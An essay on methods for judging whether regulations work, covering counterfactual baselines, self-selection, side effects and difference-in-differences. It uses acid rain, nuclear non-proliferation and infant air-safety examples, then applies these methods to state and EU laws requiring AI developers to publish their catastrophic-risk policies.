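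In *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003), Hovi and colleagues describe their remaining disagreement with Young. They call their measure imperfect, and they take Young to think it so deeply flawed that researchers should stop trying to score effectiveness. The formula itself seems harmless, and it at least makes people state their baseline. But publishing a score without the range of plausible baselines makes it look far more precise than it is.

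### Comparing members with non-members

Instead of asking experts, researchers can try to build the baseline from countries that stayed outside a regime. The main difficulty is that countries decide for themselves whether to join. Sweden signed the Helsinki Protocol and cut its sulphur emissions by 80%. The United Kingdom didn't sign and cut its own by 35%. The difference is 45 percentage points, but Helm and Sprinz put the cuts without the regime at 76% for Sweden and 29% for the United Kingdom. Then

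80 − 35 = (80 − 76) + (76 − 29) − (35 − 29) = 4 + 47 − 6.

The regime's effect on Sweden is only 4 points. The 47 points are the additional amount Sweden would have cut without the regime. The 6 points are the regime's effect on the United Kingdom, which changed its behaviour without signing. Thomas Gehring, a researcher whom Helm and Sprinz cite, concluded that the regime had mobilised domestic politics in countries that stayed out of the protocol, including the United Kingdom, Spain and Poland.

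Self-selection could be an even bigger problem for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of its members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and many of them may never have wanted any. Here are some invented figures for 100 countries:

| | Never wanted the bomb | Might want the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 72 countries | 8 countries |
| Non-members | 8 countries | 12 countries |
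| Chance of starting a weapons programme as a member | 0% | 40% |
| Chance of starting one as a non-member | 0% | 50% |

On average, 3.2 of the 80 members (4%) and 6 of the 20 non-members (30%) start a programme, so the treaty seems to reduce the chance by 26 percentage points. But if membership lowers the chance from 50% to 40% for the 20 countries that might want the bomb and has no effect on the other 80, its average effect is 2 points.

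A statistician can correct for this by comparing only countries that wanted the bomb equally before they decided whether to join. But governments rarely announce such wishes, so she has to infer them from evidence such as whether a country has hostile neighbours and which other arms treaties it has signed. Some self-selection may remain. For example, the eight members that might want the bomb could have been less eager than the twelve non-members from the start, with a 40% chance of starting a programme whether or not they joined the treaty. The table would then show the same figures even though the treaty had no effect.

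Comparing members with non-members can also understate what a treaty achieved. If a country drops its plans because its rival has joined, the treaty has reduced proliferation outside its membership. Ignoring the 6 points in the United Kingdom would likewise understate the effect of the acid rain regime.

### Rules that might backfire

Young's objection about side effects applies to rules that reduce the risk they target but lead people to do something more dangerous. For example, many airlines let infants fly on a parent's lap. Requiring a separate child seat would protect infants in a crash, but families would have to pay for another ticket, and some might drive instead, which is usually more dangerous per mile than flying.

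Some invented figures show how little driving it would take to cancel the benefit. Suppose families make a million trips a year with an infant on a lap. If they all kept flying, the seats would prevent 0.5 deaths a year. A million trips by car would cause 5 more deaths than the same trips by air with an infant on a lap. If s is the share of families that switch to driving, the rule saves lives overall only if

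0.5(1 − s) > 5s,

which means that s must be less than 0.5/5.5, or about 9%. Researchers who counted only deaths on aircraft would report that the rule worked whatever the value of s.

The estimate of 5 extra deaths may be too high, however. The families most likely to switch are those with short journeys, on which driving adds less risk. Some families would stay at home and avoid both risks, and parents with an infant in the car may drive more carefully than average. If there were only 2 extra deaths, the rule would save lives as long as fewer than 20% of families switched. Whether the rule does good or harm therefore depends on how families would respond, which nobody can observe before it comes into force. A government could try to keep the share of families who switch low by requiring airlines to provide the seats cheaply.

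A safety measure can also do harm by taking away something useful. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors and burned more fossil fuel. Burning it pollutes the air, and expensive electricity may lead people to heat their homes less in winter. A comparison with a world where the undamaged reactors kept running has to allow for the earthquake's damage to other power stations, which would probably have made electricity scarcer anyway. The government might also have closed the reactors for only a few months of inspections. If other causes kept the reactors closed for most of the time, the shutdown did much less harm, compared with keeping them running, than its total length suggests.

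The comparison must also include the accidents that the shutdown may have prevented. Suppose a shutdown causes 1,000 deaths through pollution and cold, and another major accident would kill 20,000 people. The shutdown then saves lives on average if it reduces the chance of such an accident by more than 5 percentage points. Someone who counted only recorded deaths would see the 1,000 but miss the benefit, because the accident usually wouldn't have happened even without the shutdown.

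People sometimes claim that a safety regime made a difference without constructing a baseline. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for powerful AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) write that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people who could have been saved by nuclear power if regulation hadn't made it so expensive. They may be right, but they don't say how many more reactors countries would have built under lighter rules, when, or which fuels the reactors would have replaced. Lighter rules might also have led to an early accident that turned the public against nuclear power, and countries might then have built fewer reactors.

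Winter and Bullock also think the American government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight than its 1992 attempt to regulate home taping, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. This is a reasonable warning about regulating fast-changing technology, but it compares a lightly regulated technology with a different, more regulated one. To find out what the hands-off approach did, we would need to compare the internet with a more regulated internet.

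### What could AI rules have changed?

According to Winter and Bullock, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has similar requirements. It is fairly easy to check whether companies comply with such a law by looking for the documents, but much harder to find out what effect it has.

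The acid rain treaty shows that compliance can be a poor measure of a treaty's effect. Its members promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, but experts thought that Europe as a whole would have cut them by 41% without the treaty. A typical country could therefore have kept its promise without doing anything differently. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety policies voluntarily, so a law requiring them to do so may change little.

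Suppose a law covers five developers and all five publish a policy, but four of them would have done so anyway. Compliance is 100%, but the law raises the share of developers with a published policy by only 20 percentage points. If publishing a policy makes a developer 10 percentage points more likely to test its models properly before release, the law raises the average likelihood of proper testing by 0.2 × 10, or 2 percentage points. It would reduce the risk of catastrophe by even less, unless proper testing always prevented one.

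That calculation could also be too pessimistic. A company can weaken a voluntary policy whenever it likes, as critics say Anthropic and OpenAI have done. If a law stops the other four developers from abandoning their policies under pressure from competitors, it has an important effect that comparing the years before and after would not show. A law might also make companies follow their policies more closely if a regulator can punish them for failing to. To measure this, researchers would need to know what the companies do internally, which the published documents may not reveal.

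Some effects may come much later. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to spend freely on expertise, information and legal powers, so that they can regulate well if AI becomes dangerous. They point out that the institutions for this take years to build. If their plan works, it will mainly affect decisions in a crisis that may never happen, so a study of AI incidents over the first two years would probably miss its effect. Young similarly complained that the Oslo-Potsdam measure counts changes in emissions but leaves out what governments learn.

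Winter and Bullock argue that the stakes are so high that even a 5% chance of a positive effect would justify a measure's cost. But they don't estimate how much better a prepared government would do than an unprepared one, which is the benefit of paying for preparation. They also assume that preparation would have almost no effect on innovation. A fair test of the plan would have to allow for a government misusing its added powers.

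### Could state laws serve as a comparison?

When American states adopt similar laws at different times, researchers can often compare the early adopters with states that haven't adopted one yet. In this method, called difference-in-differences, they take the change in outcomes in the early state and subtract the change in the other state over the same period. The two states can start at different levels of safety, but the method is valid only if their outcomes would have changed by the same amount without the law and one state's law has no effect in the other.

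The second requirement is a serious problem for AI. Developers usually release the same model across the whole country. Suppose that California's law takes effect a year before New York's and leads a company to make its model safer everywhere, with these invented results:

| | Serious incidents per million users before | After California's law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 10 | 7 | −3 |
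| New York | 10 | 7 | −3 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is −3 − (−3) = 0. The table would be the same whether incidents would have fallen to 7 without the law, so that it did nothing, or would have stayed at 10. In the second case the law prevented 3 incidents per million users in both states, and the estimate leaves out that entire effect. Adding a third state, such as Illinois, wouldn't help, because people there would be using the same model too.

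A company might also make some changes to its model only for Californians and others for everyone. If incidents fell from 10 to 6 in California and from 10 to 8 in New York, and would have stayed at 10 in both states without the law, the method would give an estimated effect of −2. The law's real effect would be −4 in California and −2 in New York.

The same method can exaggerate a law's effect on other outcomes. If a law leads a company to move 100 jobs from California to New York, California loses 100 and New York gains 100, so the difference between the two changes is −200. An opponent who said the law destroyed 200 jobs would be badly wrong, because the country as a whole has lost none.

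State comparisons could still work for effects that mostly stay within a state. For instance, if a state law protects employees who report safety problems, researchers could check whether reports rise faster among employees there than elsewhere. They would also have to check whether the rise came from more problems or just from more willingness to report them.

Comparing developers would usually make more sense than comparing states. If a law covers only the largest developers, researchers can compare them with slightly smaller ones before and after it takes effect. Nationwide release is then less of a problem, because each developer has its own models. But the largest developers tend to have the most capable models, whose dangers may grow faster. The smaller developers may copy the safeguards that the law requires their rivals to publish, and some may deliberately stay below the size at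 which the law applies. The study would also include very few companies, so one serious incident could decide the result. Campbell and Ross could count hundreds of deaths a year and were still unsure what effect Connecticut's crackdown on speeding had.

Researchers might learn more from details that differ between the laws. Suppose California requires developers to publish one kind of information from a certain date, and New York requires another kind a year later. If developers rarely published either kind before, but start publishing each shortly before its deadline, that would be good evidence that the laws changed what companies publish, because the timing would be hard to explain otherwise. To find out whether the laws also made a catastrophe less likely, researchers would still have to estimate what companies, regulators and competitors did differently because of the new information,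 and how much those changes reduced the risk.
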